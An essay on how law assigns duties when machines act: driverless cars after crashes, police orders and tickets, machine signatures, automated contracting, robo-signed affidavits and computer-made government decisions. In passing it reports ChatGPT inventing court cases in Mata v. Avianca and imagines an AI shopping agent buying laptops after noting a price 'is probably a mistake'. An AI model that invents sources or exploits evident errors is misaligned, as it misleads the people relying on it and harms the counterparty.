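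The car can perform some of the duty by stopping, staying where it is and transmitting its insurance details. Chapter 550 also requires reasonable assistance to anyone hurt, including arranging transport to a hospital. A remote employee can arrange transport by calling an ambulance, but neither the employee nor the car can press on a wound. By offering three alternatives, the legislature made compliance easier but left it unclear who commits the offence if nobody complies. A human driver who abandons a badly injured person in Texas commits a felony.

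Florida's section on the duty to give information and render aid does not apply to a fully autonomous car if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the car can alert them itself. A phone call to the police therefore removes the duty to render aid as well as the duty to give information. South Dakota requires the system to "satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator". That makes sense for a hand signal, which an indicator light can replace, but not for first aid.

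The loss may be small in a city where paramedics arrive within minutes, but it is larger on an empty road at night, where the driver may be the only person able to help. A human driver also gets out to see what has happened. A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed how much this can matter. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

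Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is usually sensible, but almost any human driver would have checked where the pedestrian was before moving. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise had omitted from a report to NHTSA that the car dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The duty to report had passed to a company that prosecutors could punish for breaking it, but no comparable rule required anyone to look under the car.

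### Obeying a police officer

Traffic codes require drivers to follow an officer's directions, even when these contradict a signal. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars over this duty. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind the recall. A Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A careful human who lost sight of the officer would probably have waited.

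A court might fine a human driver who misread an officer's signal, and only that driver might learn from it. Waymo instead updated its software, finishing by November 6, before it filed the recall. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Correcting every driver at once is an advantage over ticketing them one by one, provided that the correction works. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed the update.

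Texas deals with the same duty partly by requiring a company to file a plan before it runs a commercial service without human drivers. The plan must explain how police, firefighters and ambulance crews can reach a "fleet support specialist", tow the car, and recognise whether the system is engaged. A human driver has to understand an officer's order, but officers dealing with a driverless fleet also have to know the company's procedures. In a city with competing services, they may have to know several companies' procedures.

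### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

When a commercial truck stops on or beside a highway, federal rules require its driver to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. The driver has to walk along the road and place them at set distances from the truck, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this.

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let such trucks use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024 because it did not think the companies had shown that beacons would be at least as safe. The objection has some force, because a triangle 100 feet behind a truck can warn traffic before the truck comes into view around a bend, which a beacon on the cab cannot do.

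The companies argued that a beacon can start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along a motorway at night to set it up. Aurora challenged the refusal in court. In October 2025 the agency gave it a temporary waiver to use the beacons. While the waiver lasted, the agency did not have to count a light on the roof as a warning triangle on the road.

### Ticketing an empty car

Police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers one night in late September 2025 when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody inside. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* reports that the officers issued no citation "because there was no driver to cite". They contacted the company instead.

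California law did specify who was operating the car. Since 2012, the Vehicle Code had defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, the person who caused the technology to engage. But the officers had no procedure for issuing a ticket, because a driver ordinarily signs a traffic ticket at the roadside, promising to deal with the charge, and no operator was there to sign.

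Since July 1, 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed an officer who sees a traffic violation by a driverless car to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The law's sponsor, Phil Ting, described it as treating driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. The notice must identify at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate (California Legislature, 2026), but it doesn't have to name a driver.

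According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who issues a notice of noncompliance leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to someone the manufacturer has sent to the scene. The officer may first tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car's driving put others in danger and asked for a priority review. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

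The memo does not mention a fine, and Piedmont Exedra points out that the bill sets no specific punishment for the violation itself. This is the main weakness of Ting's comparison, because a person who makes an illegal U-turn is fined, while Waymo receives a notice to forward to the department. The department uses the notices to track safety and decide on permits, so any penalty for Waymo comes later and depends on officials' judgement.

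Parking tickets give some idea of what fines would achieve. San Francisco can already issue them to Waymo, because a parking ticket applies to a vehicle and its owner and doesn't require a driver. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* (2026) reports $957,008 in fines since January 2025, or about $115 a ticket.

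Part of the increase comes from the growth of Waymo's Bay Area fleet, from just over 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. But the fines have not stopped the company's cars from parking illegally. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one of them was driving around San Francisco with a ticket still on its windscreen.

Restricting a permit has worked faster. On November 9, 2026, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California banned the company from the state's freeways starting November 11, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Nobody had been hurt in the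 construction-zone incidents. When Waymo filed a recall over them that month, it still had no permanent fix for driving into closed lanes.

The lack of a fine matters less if California officials use AB 1777's notices to build a record that leads to decisions like this one. The effect of the notices would then depend largely on whether officials also act on minor violations, because a company is unlikely to lose its permit over an illegal U-turn alone. The California State Assembly's *AB 1777* analyses an earlier version of the bill, which would have let the department respond in steps by restricting where, when, how fast or in what weather a car could drive.

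The legislature has since passed a law that, from 2028, will let local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

A permit can serve as a driving licence only if companies must meet a meaningful standard to get it and face consequences if they lose it. California makes manufacturers test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Trucks must cover ten times as many miles. Companies must also present a safety case.

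Texas mainly asks companies to state in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law, are insured and can stop safely if the system fails. If the paperwork is complete, the department must approve the application, and the authorisation never expires. Before restricting a vehicle, the department must show that operating it has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company asks for a hearing and the state doesn't hold one within 60 days of its final decision, the restriction ends automatically. These rules would have made it hard for a Texas regulator to act as quickly as California did in November 2026.

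### The people in the British and German schemes

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, so the law does not have to call the software a driver. In a car that may need a human to take over, the person in the driving position is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is engaged. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take control and the user fails to do so in time.

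The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties, such as carrying insurance and reporting accidents. The Law Commission of England and Wales had proposed this division while preparing the reform, and the American Uniform Law Commission considered it for its own act. The American drafters called it "thoughtful" but preferred to give all of a driver's duties to the provider, because splitting them would make it less clear which responsibilities are a human's and which are a company's.

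The British split makes better use of a person already in the driving seat, who can check on an injured cyclist when a company in another city can't. An empty taxi has no such person, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge. Regulators can fine the companies and suspend or withdraw their authorisations. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and senior managers can be guilty as well as the company. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

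Germany has kept a human in the role, but outside the car. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving lets driverless vehicles operate in officially approved areas as long as a "technical supervisor" can intervene. The supervisor must be a natural person but doesn't have to watch the road continuously, and the law doesn't require one supervisor for each vehicle.

The supervisor's duties cover the situations in which a driverless car most needs a human. If the system can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must switch the system off when necessary. If the car has stopped itself for safety, the supervisor must contact the passengers and arrange whatever is needed to protect traffic. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's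 duties.

Germany's approach is more expensive than Florida's, and a supervisor handling several stopped cars at once may not reach the right one in time. But a German police officer at a crash can call a person who has the authority to stop the car and a legal duty to use it. If the supervisor ignores that duty and someone gets hurt, a prosecutor can charge the supervisor for that failure without having to treat the supervisor as the driver.

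## Signing, contracting and certifying by machine

Courts have been deciding since the 1860s when to accept a signature made by machine. Their answers vary partly because a signature can serve three purposes. On a lease, it shows assent, meaning that the signer agrees to the terms. On a cheque, it also identifies the signer, so that the bank knows whose money to pay out. On an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, the signer uses it to assure the court that the contents are true and to accept a penalty if they are false. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation.

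In *Consideration and Form* (1941), Lon Fuller gave three reasons why the law requires formalities such as signatures and seals. Their evidentiary function is to leave proof of what people agreed. Their cautionary function is to make people stop and think before they sign or seal something. Their "channelling" function is to give people a recognised way of making a promise legally binding, so that a judge can easily tell a contract from casual talk.

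Software performs the evidentiary and channelling functions of legal formalities well. A time-stamped log is often better proof than a handwritten signature, and a button marked "place order" signals a commitment as clearly as a wax seal did. The cautionary function is harder to perform, since a program can sign a thousand orders an hour without pause, and the person who set it up may have thought about the matter only once. None of the three functions quite covers vouching, because a formality can prove that someone swore to a fact without proving that they knew it.

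### Copper wires and rubber stamps

In *Howley v. Whipple* (1869), New Hampshire's highest court considered contracts made by telegraph. The law required some contracts to be in writing, but someone who sends a telegram never touches the paper that reaches the other party. The court reasoned that the sender authorises the telegraph operator to write on their behalf, and that it did not matter whether the operator's pen was an ordinary steel one or "a copper wire a thousand miles long". The sender had already chosen the words and decided to send them, so the operator and the wire were only the means of writing them down.

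In *Goodman v J Eban Ltd* (1954), the English Court of Appeal accepted a rubber stamp as a signature by two judges to one. A solicitor who wanted to sue a client for unpaid fees first had to deliver a bill that was either signed or accompanied by a signed letter. Goodman, who practised alone under a firm's name, had stamped the letter with a facsimile of that name. The majority accepted the stamp because Goodman had applied it himself to authenticate the letter.

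Lord Justice Denning dissented. He argued that a handwritten signature assures the reader that the signer has given the document personal attention, whereas anyone in an office can use a stamp and the client cannot tell who did. He pointed out that people use "rubber stamp" as an insult to mean "the thoughtless impress of an automaton".

The majority was probably right about Goodman, who had in fact attended to the letter. But Denning had noticed that readers draw conclusions from a signature, and that these may be false because of office arrangements the reader can't see. This mattered a great deal once offices began to produce signatures by the million.

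### How a contract binds a company when nobody knew of it

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) covers even contracts that no human sees on either side, unlike telegrams, whose senders know what they say. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, wrote the act as a model for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer.

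The act's official commentary uses the example of a car maker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. With a few details added, the contract forms like this:

1. The car maker programs its purchasing system to reorder brake pads when stocks run low. It also agrees with the supplier to do business electronically, which the act requires, though a court can infer this agreement from how the two companies behave.
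2. Stocks fall, and the system sends an order for 5,000 brake pads in the car maker's name. In the act's terms the system is an "electronic agent", a program that acts without an individual reviewing what it does.
3. Section 9 attributes the order to the car maker, because a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. If the order includes the car maker's name as a signature, the section attributes that too.
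4. The order reaches the supplier's system. Under section 15 the supplier has now received it, even if none of its employees knows.
5. The supplier's system checks that the order is within its limits and confirms it. Under section 14, the two systems can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.
6. Ordinary contract law then settles the terms, and whether fraud or a mistake undoes the deal.

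The car maker can't avoid the contract by arguing that nobody there intended to buy brake pads that night, because, according to the commentary, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The company agreed in advance to a class of purchases and left the timing of each one to the machine.

This is an attribution rule, and it needs very little pretence. The commentary calls an electronic agent a tool. Despite the name, it is not an agent in the traditional legal sense of a person acting for someone else. The commentary explains that section 9 prevents anyone from attributing a signature to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it. In a similar move in 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

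The drafters thought computers might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent in light of that possibility. Legislatures have seen little need to rewrite the rule since. In March 2026, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* still contained the 1999 wording on contracts that no individual had reviewed.

Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. The version in the U.S. Code (2011) prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because its making involved electronic agents, so long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So if a thief takes over a company's purchasing system, E-SIGN does not make the company responsible for the thief's orders.

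Congress also excluded some documents from E-SIGN's general rule, including wills, divorce and adoption papers, court filings, and notices that a family is about to lose its home, electricity or health insurance. Haste or inattention does serious harm with most of these documents, which fits Fuller's cautionary function. The exclusion does not ban electronic versions, and some states have since passed laws allowing electronic wills.

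Both acts treat oaths and notarisation more strictly than contracts. An electronic signature can replace a handwritten signature and a seal, but it must belong to the person authorised to notarise the document or administer the oath. The 1999 commentary describes a notary who is in the room with the buyer of a house, checks the buyer's identity and swears to it. Most states now let notaries do this over video, but a notary must still do it.

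### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

Under section 10 of the uniform act, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website can usually cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly. But when the machine itself makes a bad contract, the act leaves the matter largely to the general law of mistake, under which the outcome depends on what each party knew.

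The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how awkward that is when nobody knew anything. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market liquid. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program could then no longer read prices from other exchanges, and orders on Quoine's exchange dwindled.

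Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine to trade with. Quoine's system calculated from the few remaining orders that the customers might not be able to repay, so it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever there were too few real orders to calculate a sensible price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for roughly 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

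Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. The court readily found that the programs had made contracts. It relied on an English case in which insurers had loaded their prices and acceptance rules into software that issued policies by itself. Each policy bound the insurers even before they learned it existed.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one party was mistaken about something fundamental and the other knew it or, in some circumstances, should have known. Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where anyone would have seen that the price was wrong. Four of the five judges thought this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting or making a final check of the terms.

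The majority instead considered what the programmer knew and intended. For a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, it asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and had set out to exploit this. The court counts what the programmer, or whoever is running the program, knows at any time from when the code is written until the contract forms. Otherwise a company could discover that its software was profiting from other people's errors, leave it running, and argue that the programmer had been innocent.

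The trial judge had found that B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also one of its directors, chose the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered customers trading with borrowed money. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim. The majority also doubted that there had been a mistake about price, since the programs had worked as programmed. In its view, the customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's exchange would work.

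Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 itself thought there had been a breakdown, and emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

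The majority's rule is more predictable, which matters because a program may resell what it has bought within seconds. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance replied that a court could refuse to cancel a trade if doing so would hurt an innocent buyer, and nobody had claimed that canceling these trades would. On these facts his result seems fairer. The majority's test also slightly favors programmers who give little thought to why anyone would pay 250 times the market price, although the "should have known" part of the test limits this.

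### When the program is an AI agent

The majority could trace B2C2's price back to the person who had typed it in. This is much harder when an AI agent composes its own offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls this the "Knowledge Issue": if no human took part when the contract was made, it is unclear whose mental state a court should examine.

Suppose a shop's AI agent offers a $2,000 laptop for $20 by mistake, and a customer's AI agent buys fifty of them overnight. The developer who trained the customer's agent knows nothing about laptops or this customer, so the developer's state of mind can't show whether the purchase was meant to exploit the mistake. The customer's instructions are better evidence. "Look for prices that must be errors and buy before the shop notices" would show that intention, while "find me some cheap laptops" would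 not. The majority's reference to whoever is running the program could allow this approach.

But the agent's records might contain a line such as "this price is probably a mistake, so buy quickly". If a human employee had thought that, a court would very likely treat the employer as knowing it. Courts could extend the same rule to an AI agent without deciding whether it knows anything, much as the uniform act attributes an agent's orders to its user without deciding whether the agent wants what it orders. *Quoine* doesn't settle the point, because B2C2's software could not have produced such a line.

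UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, considered writing a rule on state of mind and decided against it. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish, covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that contract law varies too much for a single rule and that judges should identify the relevant factors in each case.

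The model law is firmer on attribution. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide, this person may be renting the system from another company and have little control over how it works. Under article 10, a party generally can't excuse breaking the law by saying that a machine did it. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in the article that makes automated contracts valid, in case it implied that the system had a will of its own.

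Article 8, which countries can leave out, would help the shop. Under it, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The shop could not reasonably have expected to sell at $20. It is less clear whether the customer should have known, because the customer was asleep when the agent bought the laptops but would have seen the problem at breakfast. The guide sets the moment the shop's system acted as the time for judging the shop's expectations, but it sets no time for judging the customer's knowledge. A court that judged the customer's knowledge as of breakfast would reach the same result as Mance.

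Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what happens if a system goes wrong. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this warning was not part of its contract with B2C2. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting a set of standard terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute. The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025, but it had not yet approved the May 2026 draft of these terms.

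### Affidavits signed in bulk

People can agree to contracts in advance because they are free to commit themselves to deals whose details they don't know, but nobody can vouch in advance for facts they will never check. This difference caused problems for American mortgage companies after the housing crash of 2007 and 2008.

In states where a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, lenders usually tried to win without a trial by filing an affidavit. In it, an employee swore, from personal knowledge of the records, that the borrower had defaulted and owed a certain sum. As defaults multiplied, lenders set up teams to sign these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led one such team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, which allows about a minute for each in an ordinary working month. He had not personally checked the facts he swore to, and he often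 signed without a notary present.

The press called this "robo-signing", although the signers were human. A machine could have done the same work, and its signature would have given the courts just as much information. In the autumn of 2010 GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures in many states. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It covered other abuses too, and much of the money took the form of relief for borrowers. It also required the servicers to make sure that people who signed affidavits had personal knowledge of what they swore to.

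At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed one another's names and notaries certified the signatures. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty over a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulent documents, and in 2013 she was sentenced to five years in prison. Like many of the DocX signatures, Stephan's gave no assurance that the facts were right, but his did identify the signer.

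The affidavits mattered even if the lenders' defenders, who called all this a technicality, were right that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. Each affidavit stood in for a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could have questioned, and a judge had no way to tell an accurate affidavit from an inaccurate one by the same signer.

A computer could probably have compared the loan records more accurately than Stephan's team did. If so, the sensible reform is to let courts accept the output as a computer's work. Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party authenticate the output of an electronic process without calling a witness, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. The certifier vouches for how the system works, which a person can know, and doesn't have to pretend to have examined each loan.

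### Letters and briefs with a lawyer's name on them

A debt collection agency kept writing to Christ Clomon about $9.42 it said she owed. Some of the letters had the letterhead and signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the agency. Jackson had approved the standard wording and allowed the agency to print his signature. A computer produced about a million letters a year with his signature, and Jackson did not look at the debtors' files or know who was getting the letters.

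In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the letters broke the law against deceptive debt collection. The court reasoned that a lawyer's signature implies the lawyer has formed an opinion about this particular debtor, and Jackson had formed none. He had willingly let the agency use his signature, which the law generally allows, but this made its computer's letters appear to reflect a legal judgment that no lawyer had made. Denning had worried about the same false impression forty years earlier.

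A disclaimer can correct that impression. In 2005 the same court accepted a law firm's collection letter which stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account. An AI system could lawfully write a letter like that in the right circumstances. But debtors have less reason to fear such a letter, and the agency wanted Jackson's name in large part to frighten them.

Lawyers have less room to disclaim responsibility for court filings. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a signed filing must first make a reasonable inquiry, and certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. In 1989 the US Supreme Court called this the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility". At the time only the individual signer could be penalised, but since 1993 the lawyer's firm has normally shared the penalty.

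In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline passenger sued over an injured knee. Steven Schwartz, one of his lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

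The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but faulted the lawyers for signing without checking and then standing by the fake cases after the court had raised doubts. LoDuca would have been just as much at fault if Schwartz had invented the cases without a computer. The rule had never depended on who or what wrote the draft, so it did not need to be amended to deal with AI.

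Courts have since become less patient. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated, and said lawyers must personally read every authority they cite. The same year, a federal judge in Alabama decided fines were not working, so she removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One had added the false citations, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names.

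A legislature could deem an AI system's signature on a brief to be a lawyer's, but the court would then have nobody to punish, as with the crane supervisor. A better AI system would produce fewer false citations, but the court would still have nobody to punish for them, so the errors today's systems make are not the only reason to keep a human signer.

### The president's autopen

The US Constitution requires the president to sign a bill if he approves it. For years, White House lawyers were unsure whether he could do so with an autopen, a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a person's signature. The Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concluded that once the president has decided to approve a bill, he can sign it by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for example by autopen. The department's lawyers emphasised that they were not suggesting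 he could delegate the decision itself.

They reached this view by looking at what "sign" meant in the common law when the Constitution was written, a method that the Justice Department (2011) later recalled in another opinion. The common law had long let one person sign for another who authorised it. *Howley v. Whipple* rests on the same idea. President Obama relied on the 2005 opinion in May 2011, when he was in France and an important surveillance law was about to expire. The machine signed the bill extending it in Washington, and the extension took effect. *What Does “Sign” Mean?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discussed whether signing by machine would make the law invalid.

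The dispute over Joe Biden's autopen is about whether the president had decided at all, which nobody doubted in Obama's case. Near the end of his term, Biden granted clemency to thousands of people, and the autopen signed many of the documents. From March 2025 Donald Trump argued that Biden had not known about some of them and that they were therefore void. A Republican-led House committee reached a similar conclusion that October, citing the lack of records showing Biden's decisions. Biden maintained that he had made every decision himself.

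On December 2, 2025, Trump declared the autopen documents invalid, but it is doubtful that a president can undo a predecessor's completed pardon by announcement. In the column *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden’s Pardons?*, Green (2026) argued that the pardons are invalid but conceded that no court had ruled on the question and that nobody freed by them had been arrested again.

The use of an autopen is the weakest part of the case against Biden's pardons. The Constitution requires a signature for bills but prescribes no form for pardons, and a federal appeals court noted in 2024 that the Constitution does not require pardons to be in writing. A pardon's validity would therefore depend on whether Biden chose to grant it, not on whether it was signed by machine or by hand.

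The harder question is how much Biden had to decide himself. He told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he had approved the standards for the large groups of prisoners whose sentences he shortened, and the newspaper reported that he had not approved every name. Jackson similarly approved the debt collectors' letter but not the individual debtors who received it. But Clomon's letter misled her into thinking that a lawyer had considered her case, whereas a pardon doesn't imply that the president considered each case. Presidents have also pardoned whole classes of people, as Jimmy Carter did in 1977 when he pardoned Vietnam-era draft evaders without naming each one.

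Granting clemency by category works only if the category is clear enough for someone else to apply. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports emails that show Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct some of Biden's grants after he had announced them. If a president shortens the sentence of everyone convicted of a particular offence before a particular date, a clerk or a computer can draw up the list, and the president has still made the decision. But whoever draws up the list decides whom to release if the president's instruction is to release everyone who deserves mercy, even if the president signs each page by hand.

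## Computer decisions treated as an official's decisions

A president can pardon a category of people and leave a clerk or a computer to work out who belongs to it. Ministers leave even more to their staff, because statutes on benefits, visas and taxes often give every decision to a single office-holder, such as "the Secretary of State", who could not make them all. Long before governments had computers, courts therefore had to decide when someone else's decision counts as the minister's.

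### Ministers and the officials who act for them

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory from a company called Carltona. The Commissioners of Works had the power to do this, but an assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the company argued that a commissioner should have made it personally. Lord Greene disagreed because ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Under what lawyers now call the Carltona principle, a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own.

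The principle is an attribution rule. Greene justified it partly on the ground that a minister who left important decisions to unsuitable staff would have to answer to Parliament. But the principle does not apply when Parliament wanted the minister's personal judgement, and *Adams* shows how serious the consequences can be when a government misjudges this.

In July 1973 Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was being held without trial in Northern Ireland. The law allowed an interim custody order if it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A more junior minister had signed Adams's order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. Adams tried to escape twice and was sentenced to 18 months and three years in prison for the attempts. In 2009 he learned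 of a newly released legal opinion from 1974, in which a government lawyer had warned that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to consider such orders personally.

Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, relied mainly on the wording of the law. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make an order, and a separate paragraph let any of three ranks of minister sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Kerr saw no reason for the law to separate making an order from signing it if a junior minister could do both. He also noted that the power was momentous, since it could mean indefinite detention without trial, and that the workload was manageable. Merlyn Rees, a later Secretary of State than Whitelaw, had considered every order personally.

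The wrong minister had made the order, although nobody doubted that a human being had made it. The order was therefore invalid, which made the detention unlawful. Adams could not have been guilty of attempting to escape from *lawful* custody, so the court quashed both convictions.

The separate signing paragraph can also plausibly be read as showing that Parliament wanted a minister instead of a civil servant to take responsibility for each order, and that any of the three ranks would do. The ruling also drew criticism for its wider effects. Kerr provisionally thought that courts should decide whether the Carltona principle applies by looking at the statute's structure and language and the gravity of the power, without presuming that it does. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that people in government had perhaps assumed that officials could act unless the statute clearly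 required the minister to. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) also read the judgment as casting doubt on the principle.

Parliament then tried to undo the result. Ekins's *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* supported an amendment in the House of Lords, and the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 contained similar provisions. The Act's provisions treat the junior ministers' orders as always having been valid, and bar compensation claims that depend on the orders being invalid. In 2024 Northern Ireland's High Court declared parts of these provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration leaves the Act in force but puts pressure on Parliament to change it. The government proposed to repeal the provisions, then in October 2025 introduced a Northern Ireland Troubles Bill that included another attempt to validate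 the orders.

### Three clauses that let a computer decide

Greene's reasoning assumes that a minister can choose, instruct and dismiss officials. A computer is not an official, and legislatures have mostly written separate clauses for decisions made by computers.

| Clause | What it does | Who must control the computer | How someone can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Lets a computer make decisions that an official could make for the Secretary of State | An official responsible for its operation, or in some cases a contractor | Officials can revise or replace the decision; claimants can appeal to a tribunal |
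| Australian Migration Act 1958, section 495A | Treats the Minister as having made the computer's decision | The Minister | The Minister can substitute a more favourable decision in certain cases; a tribunal can review many refusals |
| Australian Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 6A | Treats the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, as having made the computer's decision | The Secretary | The Secretary can review the decision without waiting for a request; claimants can seek internal review and then go to a tribunal |

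The British clause includes "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" in its list of possible decision-makers, so no one has to pretend that an official made the computer's decision. But being responsible for a computer's operation is less than being responsible for each decision, since an official could keep a system running perfectly without knowing why it had rejected anyone.

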